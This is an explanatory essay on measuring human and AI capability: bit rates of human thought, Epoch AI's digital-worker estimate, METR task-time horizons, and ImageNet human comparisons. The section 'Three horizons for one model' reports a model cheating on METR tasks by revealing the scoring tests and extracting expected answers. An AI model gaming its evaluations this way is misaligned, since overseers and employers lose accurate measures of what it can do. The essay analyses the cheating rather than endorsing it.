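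Zheng and Meister also have to decide which differences in behaviour count at all. They ignore how hard the typist hits the keys and whether a keystroke lasts 91 or 92 milliseconds, because neither affects the text. Without such a rule the rate would have no fixed value. When someone scratches a toe, an observer could record the movement in centimetres or in microns, and the finer measurement would yield more bits. Specifying a task solves this problem. The rate is then

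I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do next, and H(A|C) is the noise, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the context C, which includes the task. H(A|C) is zero for a typist who makes no mistakes, since anyone with the manuscript knows which key comes next.

The rule is sensible, but it makes the rate depend on the task as well as the person. Zheng and Meister discard variation in how hard a typist presses the keys. For a pianist, the same variation is part of the music and would add to the bits. They leave out dancing and dreaming because a rate for these "would be hard to define, let alone measure". Their evidence therefore comes only from activities that have a correct answer, or at least a clear standard of success.

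### A billion bits at the eye

The figure for the senses is based on cones, the cells in the eye that respond to light in daytime. A cone's voltage can vary by about 100 millivolts and fluctuates at random by about 1 millivolt, so the cone has about 100 distinguishable levels. It can change level about 20 times a second. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, each cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this down to a billion, divide it by the 10 bits per second of human thought, and call the result, 10⁸, the "sifting number". They also calculate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, the same rate as the whole person, and they know of no convincing reason why the brain needs billions of neurons to reach that rate.

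The sifting number depends on where in the eye one measures the input. Zheng and Meister estimate that the million fibres running from the eye to the brain can carry at most about 10⁸ bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of 10⁷, which researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea-pig cells. With these figures, the sifting number would be between one million and ten million. Caltech's press release *Thinking Slowly* quotes Meister giving a much larger input, "the trillion" bits that the senses take in, which is a thousand times the paper's figure of 10⁹.

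More importantly, Zheng and Meister use different rules for the eye and the hand. They count every difference in light that a cone could signal under ideal conditions, but only the differences in hand movement that matter to the task. The comparison suits their question, which is how much the brain discards, but it does not show that a person sees a hundred million times faster than she thinks. If they counted only the differences in light that distinguish one letter of the manuscript from another, most of the gap would disappear.

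### Walking, tripping and the inner life

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University who was not involved in the study, accepts the figure for conscious tasks and told The New York Times that the argument was "pretty airtight". But he objected that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and said that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and a colleague, Pruszynski, made the same objection in a published Comment. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the unconscious control of movement engages most neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

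The objection is a good one even by Zheng and Meister's own rule, because staying upright on a rough path is a task with a clear standard of success. It is harder to say how far it would raise the figure. Suppose an observer tracks 20 joints, distinguishes eight positions of each, or three bits, and records them ten times a second. That gives 20 × 3 × 10, or 600 bits per second, if the joints move independently, which they don't. Distinguishing 16 positions would raise the total to 800, so it depends on how finely the observer measures as much as on how the walker moves.

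A better measurement would count only the corrections people make in response to events they could not predict. Lam and Zénon did this in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (2021), for 11 people who used a joystick to follow a target moving along a line. They processed between 1 and 12 bits per second, with higher rates when the target was less predictable. Walking involves many such adjustments at once, so its total could plausibly be much higher than 10 bits per second, although the rates for muscles that work together can't simply be added. Even 10,000 bits per second would be a hundred thousand times less than the billion bits per second at the eye.

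Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning from what the eyes see. In their example, experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of the visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning that range perfectly amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This example doesn't answer an objection about balance, but Zheng and Meister also distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner brain", which makes decisions with a few bits at a time. Sauerbrei's signals belong to the outer brain. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether 10 bits per second describes the whole human being, as Zheng and Meister claim, or only deliberate activity. The evidence supports the narrower claim, and Xie and Alanwar use the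 figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice.

Many people feel that they think far more than they can express. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion", after Elon Musk, who wants his company Neuralink to connect brains to computers because he thinks fingers are too slow. They predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, largely agrees that faster implants would bring diminishing returns, but notes that all existing measurements come from people acting through their bodies. It is still an open question whether a faster stream of thought exists inside, and whether people experience more than they can report. Zheng and Meister suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the scene, which usually shows how little they retained. But guests can describe only what they remember,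 so the test can't rule out that they briefly experienced more.

### Forty times a typist

Zheng and Meister call machines a "species that operates at much higher rates" than people and expect future roads to suit machines that think at kilobits per second, a figure they don't derive. Their evidence is that organisers let StarCraft programs compete with people through the same controls only if the programs are limited to a human rate of actions. They also expect machines to excel at every human task simply because computing power doubles every two years, which ignores the need for the right software. By their own method, a car's rate depends on the road as well as the computer. If the road offers only a few real choices each second, the car can make only a few bits' worth of decisions in that time.

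Applying the typist's calculation to a language model adds little to a simple comparison of writing speeds. If a hypothetical model writes 100 tokens a second and a token averages four characters, it writes 400 characters a second. At 1 bit per character, that is 400 bits per second, forty times the typist's rate. But both calculations use the same 1 bit per character, so the ratio is the same as if we had just timed their writing, at 400 characters a second for the model and 10 for the typist.

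The model and the typist also have different tasks. If the task is copying, a 100-megabit-per-second home network can move about 12 million characters of plain text each second, over a million times the typist's rate, and nobody takes this as a sign of thought. A model that answers a question has no manuscript to copy, so Zheng and Meister's formula would measure how far the question determines the answer. A question of 100 characters contains about 100 bits, and no answer can carry more information about the question than that. A model that takes ten seconds to write its answer therefore has a rate of at most 10 bits per second, the same as the typist's. A longer question would raise this limit, so 10 is no more fundamental than 400. The higher figure measures how much of the answer a reader could not predict, while the lower one measures how much of it the question settled.

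Neither figure measures what the text means. Bits measure how many alternatives a message rules out, and "the train leaves at two" may rule out as many as "the train leaves at six". Jiang notes that a short sentence can convey a great deal because the speakers share a language, a history and a situation. The words only have to pick out something the listener can fill in. For example, a customer who says "the usual" to a barber transmits very few bits but specifies a complete haircut.

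A bit rate is also a poor guide to difficulty. If a conjecture seems equally likely to be true or false, a mathematician who spends a year settling it produces one bit of information. A clerk who records one coin toss per second processes information about 30 million times as fast. The deductions in the mathematician's proof add no bits because they follow from what she already knew, but they are the hard part and the reason anyone would pay for her work. Converting a model's tokens into a number of human workers therefore also requires a measure of the text's value.

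## Counting AI systems as human workers

An economy that could manufacture workers might grow much faster than one that has to raise and educate them, so forecasters want to know how much labour AI systems could supply. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had enough hardware to deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI called the calculation speculative but set out its steps, so readers can see what the estimate depends on.

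### Dividing 19 trillion tokens

Epoch AI began with the number of tokens that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, produced in a day. It estimated this in two ways:

- **Hardware.** Press reports suggested that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed that the chips reach 5 to 30 per cent of their rated speed, which gives about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
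- **Usage.** ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens. Other companies' software also calls the model, which adds a quarter and brings the total to 20 trillion.

Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The usage estimate assumes 4,000 tokens per message, and halving that number would halve the estimate. Epoch AI also found its result similar to the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google's models reportedly handled. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) later pointed out that Google's counts very likely include the text that models read as well as the text they write. If models read eight tokens for every one they write, as the later article assumes, Google's models were writing only about 4 trillion a day.

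Epoch AI next had to decide how many tokens make up a person's working day. It thought that counting spoken or written words would give too low a number, because people think much more than they say. It assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, which comes to 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. Zheng and Meister's method for measuring typing would put 380 words a minute at about 32 bits per second, three times their figure for human thought.

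Epoch AI's other method uses tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, so Epoch AI multiplied that range by eight to get a day's work. The table also has a row for typing, which is not part of Epoch AI's estimate. That row uses the average of 51 words a minute from the typing study.

| What counts as a day's work | Tokens | Digital workers |
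|---|---|---|
| Typing for eight hours | 33,000 | 580 million |
| Thinking for eight hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Eight one-hour software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Eight one-hour software tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's two methods therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of 3 to 33, although both start from the same 19 trillion tokens. Epoch AI mixed the two estimates to get its median of 7 million because it did not know how much human thought one GPT-5 token is equivalent to. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but it uses many more on the software tasks.

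Some forecasters instead divide a company's computing power by the brain's. If OpenAI performs 10²⁵ operations a day and the brain's computing power is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, OpenAI would have only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is only 70 times smaller. The brain figure is also very uncertain. Over Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the result ranges from 12 million workers down to 1,200.

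### What the division assumes

Epoch AI restricts its estimate to tasks that AI systems can already do, and warns that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees. The calculation does not measure how many tasks those are. A model that could only translate, but wrote 19 trillion tokens a day, would still count as 80 million workers under the thinking route.

The thinking route also treats tokens as interchangeable, so a model that takes twice as many tokens to reach the same answer counts as twice as many workers. The task route corrects for this, at least on the kind of task that METR tested. The two routes give different results for Meta, whose employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI converts that into about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. This output equals four digital workers per employee by the thinking route, or nearly a hundred if input tokens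 count too, but only between 0.125 and 1.25 workers by the task route.

Multiplying a one-hour task by eight gives a day's work only if the day consists of eight separate jobs that can be done in parallel. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones, so hiring more programmers for an hour each would not help much.

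Counting AI systems as workers also assumes that more output can make up for worse output, which is sometimes true. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem, 100 independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, and a quick automatic test can pick it out. Without such a test, someone has to read all 100. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. More designs of the same standard would mainly have added to the researchers' reviewing work.

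In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which helps to separate these assumptions. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, and Bostrom compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over other animals.

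A daily token count multiplies the number of copies by the speed of each, so it mixes speed with collective size. Eighty million digital workers could be 80 million copies that think at human speed, or 800,000 copies that think a hundred times faster. The fast copies could finish a year-long project in under four days, while the slow ones could match them only if the project divided into about a hundred equal parts that separate copies could do at the same time. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not account for how fast the systems run. The thinking route does not measure quality, and the task route measures only whether work passes, with no credit for work that is better than the task requires.

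Having many AI workers might still lead to better ones. Bostrom argued that a system with any one of the three advantages could eventually develop the technology to gain the others. Epoch AI raises a similar possibility, that companies could assign most of their digital workers to improving AI. The leading AI companies employ only about 10,000 people in total, so even a digital workforce at the low end of the estimates would be a large addition if it could do research.

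### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR's own measure, the time horizon, avoids converting thought into tokens. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR has since enlarged the set of tasks. The calculation works as follows:

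1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times, inside a harness, the software that supplies its inputs and tools.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50 per cent.

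If p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task and h the horizon, the curve has the form

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is two hours and β is 1. The model then has even odds on a two-hour task. On a 30-minute task its odds are 4 to 1, a success rate of 80 per cent, and on an eight-hour task they are 1 to 4. The same model therefore has a horizon of two hours at 50 per cent success but only 30 minutes at 80 per cent.

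AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the system has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed took people no longer than the ones it always passed, so the time a task takes people explains only part of how hard it is for a machine.

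The people METR timed were also new to each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and an employee who already knows the project would often be much faster. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people on contrived tasks, which a program can score and in which mistakes seldom have consequences. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and has found that AI systems do worse on messier ones.

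*How to game the METR plot* makes the more technical objection that accuracy on one of METR's sets of tasks is enough to predict the trend in horizons. If so, the horizon is largely a percentage of correct answers converted into hours. The conversion is still useful, because an employer can learn more from "two hours" than from "60 per cent correct", but it adds no information about how the system works beyond what the accuracy score provides.

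METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new tasks and testing software raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

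By 2026 the best models were solving so many of METR's longest tasks that METR could no longer measure their limits. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR has warned since May that values above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results second-hand, citing the news site The Information. It reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

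### Three horizons for one model

METR's horizon also depends on what counts as completing a task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In some runs, the model submitted work in progress with hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another task, the model extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

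METR normally scores such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it scored them as successes, the estimate rose to over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, but so little data remained on the long tasks that the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five working years. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

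All three calculations use the same model behaviour, but their results differ by up to 24-fold because they depend on a judgement about how the model did the tasks. A record of passes and failures isn't enough to make that judgement. METR usually scores runs in which the model cheated as failures, which is sensible because a model that copies the expected answer hasn't shown that it can write the code. But this rule may also underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task without copying. METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so its normal score may partly measure obedience to the rules rather than skill at software.

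METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of competing models. It relied on other evidence, including test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend.

### When output is what matters

Forecasters who count workers or hours can reply that they need to predict output, not explain the thinking behind it. A combine harvester reaps differently from a farmhand, but forecasters can ignore the difference when they predict the wheat harvest. Epoch AI calculates that an hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 from a software engineer would cost $1 to $10 from GPT-5. If both fixes work, an employer has little reason to care how each was found.

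This is a good defence of measuring results, but it doesn't cover tokens, which are an input to the work rather than its result. It also gives forecasters a reason to care about cheating, since code that passes the tests only because it contains the answers is useless to an employer. How a system gets a result matters to a forecast when it affects whether the result will work outside the test.

AI companies' own records show how far activity and results can diverge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. This doesn't mean that research went four times as fast, since more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to step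 in at least once. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such measures because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

The investor Tunguz treats the need for intervention as a 50 per cent defect rate and concludes that agents roughly double the work delivered. This estimate goes beyond the evidence, because OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that succeeded. A researcher may have typed one correction or spent an hour on repairs, and OpenAI doesn't distinguish between these cases.

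The need for human help is falling. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring the training of models to 25 per cent for writing the software that runs them. A system with a horizon of a working week should succeed on well over half of four-to-eight-hour tasks, so either METR's tasks are much easier than OpenAI's or the two organisations measure human time differently.

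In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes with 80 per cent success. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He notes that a specialist may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which could explain part of the gap but not all of it. METR had not measured the newest models when he wrote most of his argument, so his comparison also relies on projecting METR's trend from a general index of AI ability.

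TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that AI agents' work can look complete but contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. OpenAI says the amount of code its researchers produce is easy to count, but nobody knows how it relates to research progress.

METR has tried to value AI systems' work by what the same result would cost if people produced it. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model in as little time as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR then let six AI models try to improve an entry that volunteers had already refined, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress,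 and their apparent gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, which would have cost roughly $2,500 and $3,750 in human labour. Newer models may do better, and the estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

The best evidence that AI output turns into progress comes from Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that AI development was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, so the finding doesn't cover whether products improved. Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D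 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster pace, so it is unclear how much of it came from AI.

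## Image classifiers and Centaur: comparing mistakes and choices as well as accuracy

Accuracy seems simpler to compare than tokens or working hours, because people and machines can take the same test. In February 2015, Microsoft researchers reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that a combination of six neural networks had an error rate of 4.94 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 5.1 per cent for humans.

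ImageNet was the basis of an annual contest that began in 2010. Each photograph has one official label out of 1,000, such as "cowboy boot" or "Siamese cat", and an answer counts as correct if that label is among five guesses. The winning error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 6.7 per cent in 2014 and 2.25 per cent in 2017, when the organisers retired this part of the contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still compares these results with the roughly 5 per cent error rate of "a trained human".

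### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

The contest's organisers reported the human figure in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014). They built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 labels, with 13 example pictures for each label. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which labels existed, so the organisers relied on two people who practised first. Annotator 1 practised on 500 photographs, then labelled another 1,500 and got 5.1 per cent wrong. Annotator 2 practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0 per cent wrong. Almost half of Annotator 2's errors came from overlooking the right label in the list.

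The human baseline was one person, who must have spent about 25 hours on the test at roughly a photograph a minute. With 1,500 photographs, chance alone makes the 5.1 per cent error rate uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points either way. The networks' lead of 0.16 points equals two or three photographs, and the organisers thought about five of the 1,500 had the wrong official label.

The choice of person matters even more. Machines had already beaten Annotator 2 in 2013, when the winning entry got 11.7 per cent wrong. At least one annotator was right on all but 2.4 per cent of the 204 photographs that both labelled, and machines didn't reach that figure until 2017. The date of "human parity" on ImageNet could therefore be 2013, 2015 or 2017.

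The Microsoft researchers were more careful than many people who later cited them. They wrote that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at object recognition in general, because machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

Russakovsky and colleagues also compared Annotator 1's mistakes with those of GoogLeNet, the network that won in 2014. About 37 per cent of the person's errors came from confusing similar animals, such as the more than 120 kinds of dog in the collection, compared with 7 per cent of the network's. Small or thin objects caused 21 per cent of the network's errors and none of the person's. A person who sees a few feathers near someone's hand can guess that they belong to a quill. Photographs with a colour or contrast filter caused another 13 per cent of the network's errors. The two error rates differed by less than two points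 and don't show these differences in the kinds of mistake.

The official labels are also less reliable than the organisers believed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation photographs, which are separate from those in the contest's final test. They found that about 12 per cent of the labels were incorrect and that a third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category. With the new labels, the measured accuracy of conventional classifiers rose by up to 1.2 per cent, and that of language models that can process images rose by 5 to 6 per cent. Part of the apparent difference between the two kinds of system therefore came from how well they reproduced ImageNet's mistakes and conventions.

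### A cat with an elephant's skin

A photograph of a cat contains both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one a system relied on. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 1,280 images in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, produced the images. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise that limited further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. They were told there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks classified the same images.

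When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. For the four networks, the figure ranged from 17.2 per cent for VGG-16 to 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. All four had correctly classified every picture that the researchers used as a source of shapes or textures, so accuracy on those pictures could not have revealed the difference.

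One explanation is that ImageNet does not require a system to recognise whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only look at patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate distant parts of a picture to each other. It had the right label among its five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs. They also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which removed most of the useful texture. The same design, trained and tested on these pictures, scored only 10 per cent by the same measure. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard network, ResNet-50, chose the shape 22 per cent of the time after normal training and 81 per cent after training on the repainted pictures. Its preference for texture therefore came from its training pictures, and researchers could change it without redesigning the network.

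Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, which gave the networks much more texture than shape to work with. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Both flaws would exaggerate the difference between people and networks.

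The usual score also doesn't show how many shapes and textures a model recognises, because it divides the number of shape answers by the number of shape and texture answers and ignores all others. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a model that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures, and another that recognises 80 per cent and 20 per cent. Both have a shape bias of 80 per cent. A model's score can also rise simply because it has become worse at recognising textures. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the original images, the participants agreed fairly well about the shapes but poorly about the textures, so many of the images may not contain a fair conflict.

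Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of visual information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept 83 per cent when they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts, it kept only 28 per cent, whereas people kept 76 per cent. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture. Local shape might mean the outline of an ear or a wheel.

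This result corrects the original claim more than it overturns it. In both experiments, the older networks depended heavily on small-scale detail and did not need the overall arrangement that people can use. Their results conflict on whether that detail is texture. The difference between networks and people has also shrunk in some newer systems. ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent of its accuracy on the 6-by-6 grid when trained with a modern method, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65 per cent. Other recent networks still depended strongly on local shape.

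### Counting shared mistakes

Tests of shape and texture can only detect the differences that researchers thought to look for. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a more general measure, error consistency, which shows how far two systems fail on the same items. It requires only a record of which items each system got right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

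Here agreement is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. If the systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose two systems each classify 90 out of 100 photographs correctly. If their errors are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 81 photographs and both to be wrong on one, so the expected agreement is 82 per cent. If they do agree on 82 per cent, κ is 0. If they agree on 94 per cent, κ is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Each system's accuracy is still 90 per cent, but seven of its ten errors are on photographs that the other also gets wrong.

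On the images with conflicting shapes and textures, they found these values:

| Comparison | κ |
|---|---|
| Person and person | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made mistakes that resembled an ordinary network's far more than a person's, even though it has feedback connections inspired by the brain and its designers had called it the best current model of the brain's object-recognition pathway.

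A high κ would not have proved that CORnet-S works like a brain. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann note that two sorting programs can always produce the same list by different steps. However, they treat shared errors as necessary for a shared strategy, which is too strict if the systems are noisy. Two people who recognise objects in the same way can still blink or lose concentration at different moments, which may partly explain why κ between people is only 0.331. Comparing the κ between a network and a person with the κ between two people is more informative than comparing it with the theoretical maximum of 1.

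The measure also depends on accuracy more than it first appears to. Suppose a person classifies 95 of 100 photographs correctly and a network classifies 75 correctly, and the network gets wrong all five that the person gets wrong. At those accuracies their errors could not overlap more, but κ is only 0.27. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that many published comparisons matched people with networks of very different accuracy, which guaranteed a low value. When two systems are equally accurate, κ equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. A κ of 0.67 therefore corresponds to copying two thirds of the answers.

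Klein and colleagues also calculated how uncertain the published values were by reanalysing a 2021 study that compared 52 networks with a handful of people on distorted photographs. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than networks were with people. But the uncertainty ranges of closely ranked networks overlapped, so the ranking was mostly unreliable. The network most consistent with people was trained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match pictures with captions. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values from 0.15 to 0.45 for recent models and people on a newer set of distorted pictures. These values are higher than those in the table, but the pictures are different, so they don't show how much networks have changed.

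The counts that Russakovsky and colleagues published in 2014 allow the same calculation for ordinary photographs and all 1,000 labels. It gives about 0.30 for Annotator 1 and GoogLeNet, and about 0.23 for the two annotators. The second value rests on only 204 photographs, and misleading labels probably caused some of the shared errors, so these values don't establish that GoogLeNet classified photographs more like Annotator 1 than another person did. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found a gap on ordinary photographs with only 16 broad categories, but the calculation suggests that the size of the gap depends a good deal on the pictures and labels, not just on the network.

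### Similarity judgements and brain recordings

A system that is nearly always right makes few errors to compare, so researchers also compare its internal responses with people's judgements. In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures, such as a dog, a cat and a hammer, and choose the one that differs most from the other two. Researchers record the pattern of activity that each picture causes in the network, find the two most similar patterns and take the third picture as the network's choice. The score is the share of trials on which the network and the person choose the same picture, and guessing would give one third. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) used 4.7 million such judgements from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects.

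*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler et al., 2022) found that larger networks trained on ImageNet classified pictures more accurately but did not consistently match people's odd-one-out choices any better. Reweighting and mixing a network's internal dimensions improved the match substantially, and the improvement carried over to new pictures. The networks therefore seem to have contained much of the information behind people's judgements, but with different weights. They represented food and animals in a fairly human way, but did worse on concepts such as sport and royalty.

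Researchers compare networks with the brain using recordings from electrodes in monkeys. They show a monkey and a network the same pictures, and for each neuron they find the weighted sum of the network's activity that best fits the neuron's responses. They then test how well this sum predicts the neuron's responses to new pictures. Until the late 2010s, networks that did better on ImageNet also tended to predict neural responses better, which raised hopes that building better classifiers would also explain biological vision.

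Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this trend has reversed. As networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70 per cent, they became better models of the monkey's object-recognition area, explaining roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses at that point. More accurate networks explained less. In a second set of recordings, they tested hundreds of networks, of which 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), predicted the neurons' responses no better than a network from 2019.

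Linsley and colleagues suspect that the most accurate networks use clues that people ignore. They asked people to teach a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the most useful parts of a photograph, then compared these parts with the pixels that most influenced each network. The best match captured about half of the variation in what people highlighted, and the match fell sharply among more accurate networks, some of which relied on backgrounds and even watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts that people had highlighted, the networks also became better at predicting neurons. A network can therefore become more accurate without becoming less brain-like, but training for accuracy alone no longer seems to increase its resemblance to the brain.

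Some recent evidence seems to conflict with the finding by Linsley and colleagues. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) compares human brain activity with eight versions of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that learns from pictures without labels. The largest versions, trained on up to 1.7 billion everyday photographs, resembled brain activity the most. The two findings may be compatible, because Linsley and colleagues ranked networks of many designs by their accuracy on ImageNet's labels, while the DINOv3 experiment varied the size and training pictures of a single design. Training on more natural scenes could make a network more brain-like even if gaining the last few points of accuracy on ImageNet makes it less so.

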